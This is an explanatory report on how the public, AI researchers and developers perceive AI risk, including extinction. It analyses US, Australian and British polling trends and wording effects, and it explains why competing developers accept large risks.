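# How the public sees AI risk, and why AI developers accept large risks when they compete

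## What do people mean by AI risk, and whose views are being compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk is the possibility that AI systems will harm people because someone misuses them, because they malfunction or pursue goals nobody intended, or because their spread through the economy leaves people worse off. The harms range from a scam call in a cloned voice to human extinction. Members of the public, academic researchers and AI companies have all voiced fears about AI, and some developers put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more while continuing to build it. Their estimates are hard to compare with opinion polls, which may ask about a different harm, or about how worried people are rather than how likely they think the harm is.

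### Kinds of harm

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It is the second edition of a review that governments ordered after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Malicious use means people using AI for fraud, political manipulation, cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such as job losses or people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, come from wide use of AI, even when the systems work as designed. Misinformation can be malicious use, as when a propagandist generates thousands of false posts, or a malfunction, as when a chatbot makes up a court case, so a survey question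 about "misinformation" can cover both.

Extinction does not appear in that list because it is an outcome that several of the causes could lead to. A terrorist with an AI-designed virus and an AI system that has escaped control require different remedies, but either might lead to extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) therefore grades severity separately from cause. It calls a risk catastrophic when it would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible, and existential when humanity could never recover its potential. Surveys of researchers tend to define existential risk somewhat more narrowly, as roughly the chance of an event that kills all humans or permanently ends human control over the future.

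There is stronger evidence for some of these dangers than for others. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) judge that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems have already done considerable harm, that effects on employment and education are building up slowly, and that the conditions that could set off an existential disaster are poorly understood. AI fraud already has victims, while people who fear extinction have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Their fear may still be right, but reasonable people have more room to disagree about it.

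The size of the harm named in a question matters as much as its kind. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Many air crashes kill more than 50 people. The figure is a serious forecast about accidents and attacks, but not an estimate of the risk of human extinction.

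### Four questions about one danger

Engineers and regulators usually define risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad it would be. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 people in the United States, takes that definition from the country's standards agency. Risk perception is how likely, how bad and how worrying people judge a danger to be, whatever its actual size. Pollsters measure it with quite different questions. They may ask how probable a harm is, how worried the respondent feels, how high the issue ranks against others (its salience), or how much of the danger the respondent would accept in return for some benefit.

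Take an invented respondent, a nurse of 45, and put all four questions to her.

| What the question measures | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is AI to wipe out humanity this century? | About 2% |
| Worry | How concerned are you about that? | Very concerned |
| Rank | Which two issues matter most to your vote? | Rent and hospital waiting times |
| Acceptance | What chance of extinction would you accept in return for cures for most diseases? | None |

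A newspaper could describe her as confident, alarmed, indifferent or uncompromising, and quote her accurately each time, yet her views are consistent. She can expect AI to go well and still be alarmed, because a two percent chance of losing everyone she knows is a lot. She can seem indifferent because her rent is due every month and she may doubt that her vote has any effect on AI. She can also be uncompromising in refusing the gamble, even though she expects to win it.

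Real survey answers show the same differences between likelihood, concern, priority and acceptance. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about nine things that might end the human race. An act of God seemed at least somewhat likely to do so to 62%, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. For AI, the figures were 44% and 46%. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. We also can't infer from people's estimates of likelihood how much risk they would accept. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of 933 Australians would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and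 20 more years of life.

### The groups

The general public is the largest group and has the least reason to hold settled views. Many people first think about AI and extinction when a pollster asks.

In surveys, "AI experts" most often means published AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 people who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at six leading venues (five conferences and one journal). Grace has led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method. Most of these researchers work on making AI systems perform better, and for many of them the technology's dangers are at most a side interest. Other studies define experts differently. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers consulted more than 270 specialists across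 all areas of AI risk, who discussed harms including energy use and inequality.

Safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI under control and how to detect dangerous behaviour in it. They know the arguments for catastrophe best, but those arguments also persuaded them to enter the field, so their average estimate of the risk is a poor guide to what other experts would conclude. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Studying AI safety may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study it, and a single survey cannot show which.

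Staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, see systems before the public does. They also depend on those companies for their salaries and often for shares. Outsiders know their opinions mainly from letters, interviews, resignations and warnings such as those some of them gave in September 2026. The heads of these companies are a separate, very small group. They have more power over what happens than any other group compared here, and the largest personal stake in their product's reputation.

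### What a poll can support

A representative poll can show how opinion divides in a whole population, within limits that statisticians can partly calculate. Suppose half of a country holds some view and a pollster questions 1,000 people chosen at random. The share found in the sample will differ a little from one draw to the next. Its typical deviation from the truth, the standard error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share and n the number of people questioned:

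√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points.

About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, so the margin of error here is 1.96 × 1.58, or 3.1 points. This is the "plus or minus 3" that newspapers print. The margin is largest when the true share is half; if it were 10%, the margin would be 1.9 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and subgroups have larger margins because they contain fewer people. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives 8 points for a subgroup of 160, so a headline about what young people think of AI may rest on a very rough number.

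The margin of error formula covers only the random error that comes from sampling. It assumes that everyone had a chance of selection, that those selected agreed to answer, and that they understood the question and replied honestly. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) estimates that the true average error of election polls is about twice what the printed margin implies. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, an analysis of 10,443 US election polls from 1998 to 2025, found that about 23% missed the result by more than their theoretical margin, where chance alone would produce 5%. Some of that excess comes from guessing who will turn out to vote, a problem that polls about AI do not have. But pollsters have no vote count against which to check answers about whether AI is frightening, as they do for elections.

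Many AI polls also draw on panels of volunteers, such as YouGov's, and Pew has found that such samples can have errors twice as large on average as random ones. These errors need not matter much for broad conclusions. An error of five points wouldn't change the finding that most people are concerned if the figure was 70%, but it could if the figure was 52%.

Question wording and order can distort poll results more than sampling error does. Early in its April 2023 poll, before naming any cause, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. That 23-point gap is much larger than the poll's stated margin of error of 3 points. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also fear the end of humanity, so some respondents must have been reacting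 to the vividness of the named cause.

Other changes of wording had little visible effect. YouGov tried three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development, with and without arguments for each side, and found support of 57%, 61% and 60%. If each version went to about a third of the sample, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 7 or 8 points, so it may have missed a smaller effect.

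### Expert surveys and personal estimates

An expert survey can show what a defined group of specialists believe without showing that they are right. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting. The respondents' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not give even odds for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the gap of about 70 years is puzzling, and Grace and colleagues could not explain it. Differences between groups of experts, or between one year's survey and the next when the wording is the same, are probably more trustworthy than any single figure.

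Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate, before the event began, was about a 50% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% to nearly the same question. People who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not a representative sample of any wider group. But the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked more than two years later, after AI had become much more capable. Nobody can say how much each of these factors contributed to the tenfold difference.

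A quoted personal estimate is the weakest evidence here. People in the field call such a number a p(doom), an informal estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It shows what one person was willing to say on one occasion, often with no time limit and no agreed meaning of "doom". Such remarks also go out of date. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He said in an interview in November 2023 that he did not expect everyone to go extinct. He may have changed his mind, or his position may have changed what he thought it wise to say. Still, company heads are so few that no larger sample is available, and their estimates are directly relevant to whether they understand the risk they are taking.

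### Why competition matters

A developer's beliefs about the danger do not settle what it will do, because the gains and the losses go to different people. In an AI race, a competition in which being first brings a large reward and precautions slow developers down, the winner keeps much of the gain, while rivals, customers and people who have never used the product share the danger. Suppose that skipping three months of tests raises a company's chance of coming first from 20% to 30% and adds one percentage point to the chance of a worldwide disaster. The owners collect all the extra expected profit. They would suffer in the disaster too, but their accounts leave out the harm to everyone else. Economists would call this harm an externality, and it may be termed the hazard externality. Bengio and colleagues observe that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before risk management,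 and Grey and Segerie count racing among the pressures that make every other kind of AI danger more likely and more severe. Formal race models try to work out how strong the incentive to take risks is, which depends on such things as the number of rivals and how much each would mind losing.

### From the first warnings to the 2023 statement

People have warned about thinking machines since computing began, but the present debate took shape in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how a machine far more intelligent than people might escape their control. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Altman published his blog post in February 2015 and helped found OpenAI later that year. The debate stayed mostly among specialists for some years. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT in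 November 2022, and in March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems.

The shortest of these texts is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading developers signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Other signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.

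The statement was easy to sign because it was short. It is about how AI risk ranks as a priority, which was the third question put to the nurse. It gives no probability, so someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could sign the same statement as someone who thought it was 50%. It also doesn't commit anyone to slow down. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented the signatures as affirming what the public already felt, and cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

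## How worried is the public about AI, and how has that changed?

About half of American adults feel more concerned than excited about AI, and only about one in ten feel more excited than concerned. Most of the rise in worry came in 2023. Some measures have barely changed since then, while others got worse between 2025 and early 2026. Adults under 30 used to be the least worried age group but are now about as worried as older adults.

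A poll can show change only if the pollster has asked the same question before. Our World in Data, a website that collects statistics on long-run trends, notes that repeated questions about AI are rare. Results from the few that exist therefore deserve more weight than a striking result from a new question.

### Repeated questions

Pew Research Center has asked American adults nearly the same question six times since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest wave surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by age.

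| Share of US adults (%) | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| – ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| – ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| – ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| – ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

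Almost all of the rise happened in the eight months after December 2022. Pew changed its wording after the first wave, which had described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people normally do, but it used identical wording in December 2022 and summer 2023, so the 14-point jump is real. Its cause is harder to identify because ChatGPT was spreading during the same months in which the open letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction came out.

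The overall figure has been flat since 2023 only because the age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park focus on the young, whose growing distrust of AI has made headlines, but the decline in the older group is almost as large and has continued through three survey waves in a row. Margins of error for age groups are wider than 1.8 points, so the trend over several years is more reliable than any single change between waves.

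Gallup found a less steady pattern in a survey it runs with Bentley University. Respondents say whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% chose "more harm" in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the latest rise only returned the figure to about its 2023 level. Among adults aged 18 to 29, however, the figure fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

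That 11-point rise in one year was the largest in any age group, but adults under 30 make up only about a fifth of American adults, so they contributed about 2 points of the 8-point overall rise. The figure for older adults must have risen by about 7 points on average. But over roughly the same year, Pew found that concern rose only 3 points in two of the older groups and fell 5 points in the third.

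A third series of polls supports Gallup's finding that opinion of AI worsened over the year. Quinnipiac University polled a random sample of 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March 2026. Its report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share expecting more good fell only from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so on balance most of the increase in those expecting more harm came from people who had previously had no view.

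The polls probably disagree partly because they ask different questions. Pew asks people to compare their concern with their excitement, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can't report having become more worried. Gallup and Quinnipiac ask people to judge harm, and that judgement can get worse as people hear of layoffs or see more fake videos, even if their feelings stay the same.

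Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac all found that more adults now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The share rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's surveys, from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in about a year in Quinnipiac's. In Pew's surveys, the rise was largest among young adults, from 61% to 73%. Jobs are therefore a plausible reason for young adults' growing distrust of AI, though none of these surveys tested the link. Views of AI's effect on the whole economy, however, did not change significantly between September 2025 and February 2026, when 45% expected it to be mostly negative and 16% mostly positive (YouGov 2026).

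### Fear of extinction

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44% over the same period.

The change among liberals is too large to be a sampling accident. Suppose each poll had included only 250 liberals. The margin of error on the change would then be:

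1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58/250 + 0.61 × 0.39/250) ≈ 0.086, or about 9 points.

Liberals moved by 19. The one-point change among conservatives, by contrast, is indistinguishable from no change.

Two surveys three years apart cannot show when worry rose, and it may well have dipped in between. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults from late November and early December 2024 in which 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov had found 46% in April 2023. Gallup's "more harm" figure also fell after 2023. If the dip was real, the alarm of 2023 partly faded and then returned, mostly among people on the left.

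### Did the September 2026 warnings move opinion?

In September 2026 prominent AI developers, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, warned about AI's dangers and called for slower development. Several pollsters conducted surveys that month.

The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which 63% of US adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. This included 17% who called it "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

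The polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the US, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

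These figures are high, but the warnings probably don't explain them. The best available test is a question Quinnipiac asked in both March and September, about whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. "More harm" went from 55% to 53%, and "more good" stayed at 34%. The large change on this question came before March, months before the warnings.

How big a change could the two polls have missed? The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll's was about the same, the margin on the difference between them is:

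√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points.

The true change in "more harm" was therefore probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, so a large swing against AI is very unlikely.

Views on the pace of development give a weaker test, because different pollsters asked about them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly, close to Labow's 64% seven months later. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the September poll gave one of the three main answers. Among people who took a position, the share saying "too quickly" was about 75% in Pew's poll and 66% in the later one. The gap is probably there because some people who choose "not sure" when a pollster offers it will otherwise say that the pace is about right. It is hard to believe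 that the warnings made people more relaxed.

YouGov drew the opposite conclusion to Quinnipiac's from its poll of 18–21 September, published as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Both may be right, because Quinnipiac's repeated question is about daily life. A warning about AI agents escaping control could make someone much more afraid for humanity without changing their view of a chatbot at the bank, so they could give the same answer about daily life in September as in March. The answers to the repeated question are strong evidence against a general turn against AI that month, but they reveal little about fear of extinction. Opinion could also have softened over the summer and hardened again in September, which two polls six months apart would not detect.

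### What people fear, and whom they trust

The September warnings were largely about AI systems acting on their own, but most Americans worry more about people misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked them to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52% don't necessarily dismiss the danger from agents, since many of them must also be among the 73% who are concerned about human survival.

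People also expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 46% thought AI's effects on society would be negative and 31% thought they would be positive. Only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives, while 31% expected positive ones. Quinnipiac found a similar gap in March, when 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. That share was 21% a year earlier.

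The two beliefs are compatible. If AI removed one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would keep theirs. Some of this optimism may still be wishful thinking.

For most people, the worry in these polls is closer to wariness than to dread. In the same YouGov poll, people could pick as many words as they liked to describe how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), followed by "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). Only 23% picked "scared", the same share as "hopeful".

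In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Only 3% had a lot. Pew found in February that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. Gallup asked about businesses in general and found that 27% of adults trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, this trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

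Many Americans apparently distrust these leaders but think they are sincere about the danger. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe it, while 26% attributed the warnings to marketing.

### Who worries most

Party has recently become the clearest dividing line in US opinion on AI. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about it. By June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. In September 2026, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and YouGov found that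 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered its risks very serious.

The change of president in January 2025 is probably part of the explanation. Donald Trump has treated AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about existential risk, and voters often take their cue from their party's leaders. Gottfried and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The parties also split over AI companies, even though the companies do not change with the presidency. The parties were nearly level in 2024, at 60% and 59%, but by 2026 only 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in the companies, compared with 65% of Democrats.

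Clearer Thinking, which measured 16 separate concerns about AI, reached a different conclusion: political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, and its statistical model, which drew on demographic traits, explained only 8% of the variation between people. This conflicts less with the September polls than it appears to. Imagine a country with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans in which 76% of one party and 54% of the other think AI is moving too fast. The average is 65%, and each party is 11 points away from it. The share of all variation in the answers that party accounts for is then:

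0.11² / (0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

A 22-point gap is large enough to matter in an election, but most of the disagreement is within the parties, and a majority of Republicans still say that AI is moving too fast.

Women worry more about AI than men. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned. Men also use AI more for many purposes. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, for example, 19% of men and 7% of women had used it to help with coding. However, most of the evidence on use suggests that familiarity with AI does not reassure people.

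In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Those who felt they knew a great deal were also more likely to be excited, by 44% to 12%. People who follow AI closely seem to be both more worried and more excited about it, while many of the others have not thought about it much.

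Wider use of AI has not made the country as a whole less worried, either. The share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49% between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's surveys, though the wording changed slightly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar rise, from half of adults having tried one of the leading AI tools by November 2024 to 72% by the time of the latest survey. Worry did not fall on any of the main repeated questions over that time. Some evidence suggests that worry now keeps people from using AI often, or that both depend on politics. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative, although more of the very liberal had tried it.

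Young adults are about as likely as baby boomers to be concerned about AI, but they are more pessimistic than older people about its effect on society. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 78% of respondents born from 1997 on were at least somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 82% of baby boomers. In Pew's February survey, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

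### Australia and Britain

Australians have become more negative about AI at about the same time as Americans. The Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, asked people to weigh AI's potential benefits to society against its potential risks (*Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The share who thought the risks were greater rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, while the share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 45% to 34%. NBC News ran a fairly comparable poll of 1,000 registered American voters at about the same time, between 27 February and 3 March 2026. In that poll, 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits, and 34% thought the reverse (The Washington Times, 2026).

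Fear of extinction has grown more slowly in Australia. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% of respondents said AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", up from 20% in 2023. The polling company surveyed 3,543 adults by text message in October 2025. Men and women hardly differed, at 26% and 24%, although women were clearly more negative about AI in general. People aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to say yes, at 32%, and those over 65 the least likely, at 21%. The overall figure is far below the 63% in the Politico poll, but Roy Morgan asked only about the next 20 years and allowed only yes or no answers, so the difference shows little about whether Australians are less worried than Americans.

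In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) drew on a survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, conducted from 16 to 22 April 2026. It found that 41% were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, while 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Among women, 18% agreed that it was positive for humanity and 44% disagreed. University students were much more favourable, with 43% calling AI positive for humanity, including more than half of male students. These results suggest that findings about young Americans may not apply in Britain, although students are not typical of young British people. After the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was growing in Britain too.

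In these surveys, more people in all three countries expected harm from AI than expected good. But Australia, Britain and the US are rich, mostly English-speaking countries where people use the same products and read much of the same news about them, so their agreement is weak evidence about opinion in China, India or even Germany.

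## Why do many people say AI could end humanity and yet rank it low?

Few of the American voters who expect AI to end humanity treat it as a voting issue. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

These figures imply that only about 2% of voters (27 minus 25) both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. The share ranking AI in their top two was therefore:

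- among those who called extinction likely, 2/27 ≈ 7%
- among everyone else, (6 − 2)/(100 − 27) ≈ 5%

These numbers are rough because of rounding, and the 2% could be anything from 1% to 3%. Still, expecting the end of humanity seems to make a voter only slightly more likely to rank AI highly. Most of those who do rank it highly are probably thinking of something else, such as jobs.

Either the 27% includes many people who don't really expect extinction, or they do expect it and have reasons to put other things first.

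### How wording moves the figure

Pollsters have asked about AI and extinction in very different ways. YouGov (2025), in a poll for Yahoo, asked 1,770 US adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true. Two months earlier, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had let people pick up to three possible causes of extinction from a list. Roy Morgan asked Australians a yes-or-no question. Rethink Priorities (2023), a think tank, set time limits of 10 and 50 years in a poll of 2,444 Americans. That same month, YouGov asked about the end of the human race with no time limit.

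| Poll | What people said about AI | Time limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Very or somewhat likely to end the human race | None | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | At least moderately likely to cause extinction | 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | At least moderately likely to cause extinction | 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | The single likeliest cause of extinction | None | 4% |
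| YouGov, US, October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely to "destroy humanity" | "At some point in the future" | 53% |
| Roy Morgan, Australia, October 2025 | "Presents a risk of human extinction" | 20 years | 25% |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Among the three likeliest causes of extinction | None | 16% |

The four results from April 2023 are the fairest to compare, because opinion in one country can't have changed much within a month. They range from 4% to 44%. The two organisations used different panels, but that could hardly produce an elevenfold difference.

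One reason for the high figures is agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to a statement whatever its content. In October 2025, majorities called each of YouGov's five predictions likely, including two that seem to conflict. In that poll, 61% said AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, and 63% said it would likely become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Since those shares add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely. Both could be true, because a machine doesn't have to be smarter than people to escape their control, but it seems unlikely that a quarter of Americans had reasoned this way.

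Pollsters can reduce the bias by reversing the statement for half the sample. Roy Morgan did this when it asked whether AI creates more problems than it solves, but not when it asked about extinction. YouGov also offered no "not sure" option for its five predictions. When the same poll asked about AI's effect on humanity as a whole, 13% chose "not sure", and people like them had to agree or disagree that AI would destroy humanity. Even so, respondents distinguished between the predictions, agreeing least with "AI will destroy humanity".

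An open time limit raises the figure too, and it can do so without anyone being confused. Take an invented respondent who thinks that AI has a 0.5% chance of wiping out humanity in any given year. The chance that it does so within *n* years is 1 − 0.995ⁿ:

- within 10 years, about 5%
- within 20 years, about 10%
- within 50 years, about 22%
- within 500 years, about 92%

Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction would call it unlikely in Rethink Priorities' poll and likely in YouGov's, without changing his mind. He might also answer yes in Roy Morgan's Australian poll, because a 10% chance is "a risk". Three quarters of respondents there rejected even this mild statement, so the result shows less concern than it seems to.

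When people choose from a list of causes, they weigh AI against other dangers, so a person can think that AI will probably destroy humanity and still leave it out if three other causes seem likelier. In August 2025, 55% of Americans picked nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports almost the same result from YouGov's list in 2023, when about 17% chose AI.

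Having to choose among rival causes can reverse a comparison between groups. In August 2025, 12% of Democrats chose AI from the list, against 18% of Republicans, but 56% of Democrats had used one of their three picks on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. In early 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that some technology would end the human race, without offering rival causes. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 46% to 37%.

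People also lose no money or reputation by giving a pollster a wrong answer, and some click without thinking or for fun. In the August 2025 poll, 3% of adults, and 6% of those under 30, named a zombie apocalypse as one of the most likely causes of human extinction. Jokes and carelessness might account for a similar few points of the 16% who named AI.

People may also hide a fear if they think it will make them look foolish. Rethink Priorities tested for this in April 2023 by asking respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% of respondents had said they thought so themselves. The higher guesses may reflect fears that some respondents hid when asked about their own views, or respondents may have overestimated how worried other people were.

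### Asking for a number

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people, so in June 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15%, the mean was 26%, the most common answer was around 1%, and 13% of people said zero. All four can describe one population. Suppose ten people answer:

0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 28, 50, 60, 85

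Their most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% (halfway between 10% and 20%), and the mean is 26% (260/10). A headline writer could report that the typical American sees a 1% chance of extinction, or that Americans put the chance at one in four.

Even a precise percentage may not be a carefully considered estimate. Some people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, and few have practice distinguishing a 1% chance from a 5% one. Rethink Priorities warned that respondents might not understand what their numbers implied. In its April poll, which offered answers in words, 66% called extinction "not at all likely". The June question allowed more time for a disaster, which explains some of the difference, but many people who would choose "not at all likely" evidently won't answer 0% when asked for a number.

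### Dread, feeling and distance

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, has studied since the 1970s why people fear some hazards far more than others that kill as many. He, Baruch Fischhoff and other colleagues had volunteers rate 30 hazards, including bicycles, X-rays and nuclear power, on qualities such as how new each was and how much control people had over it. Two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences between hazards. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Dread was the better predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while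 specialists in risk ranked it 20th.

Extinction caused by AI would presumably score high on both of Slovic's dimensions. His work can therefore explain why people readily call AI dangerous and why 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate it in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll. But it also predicts strong fear, which makes AI's low rank more puzzling.

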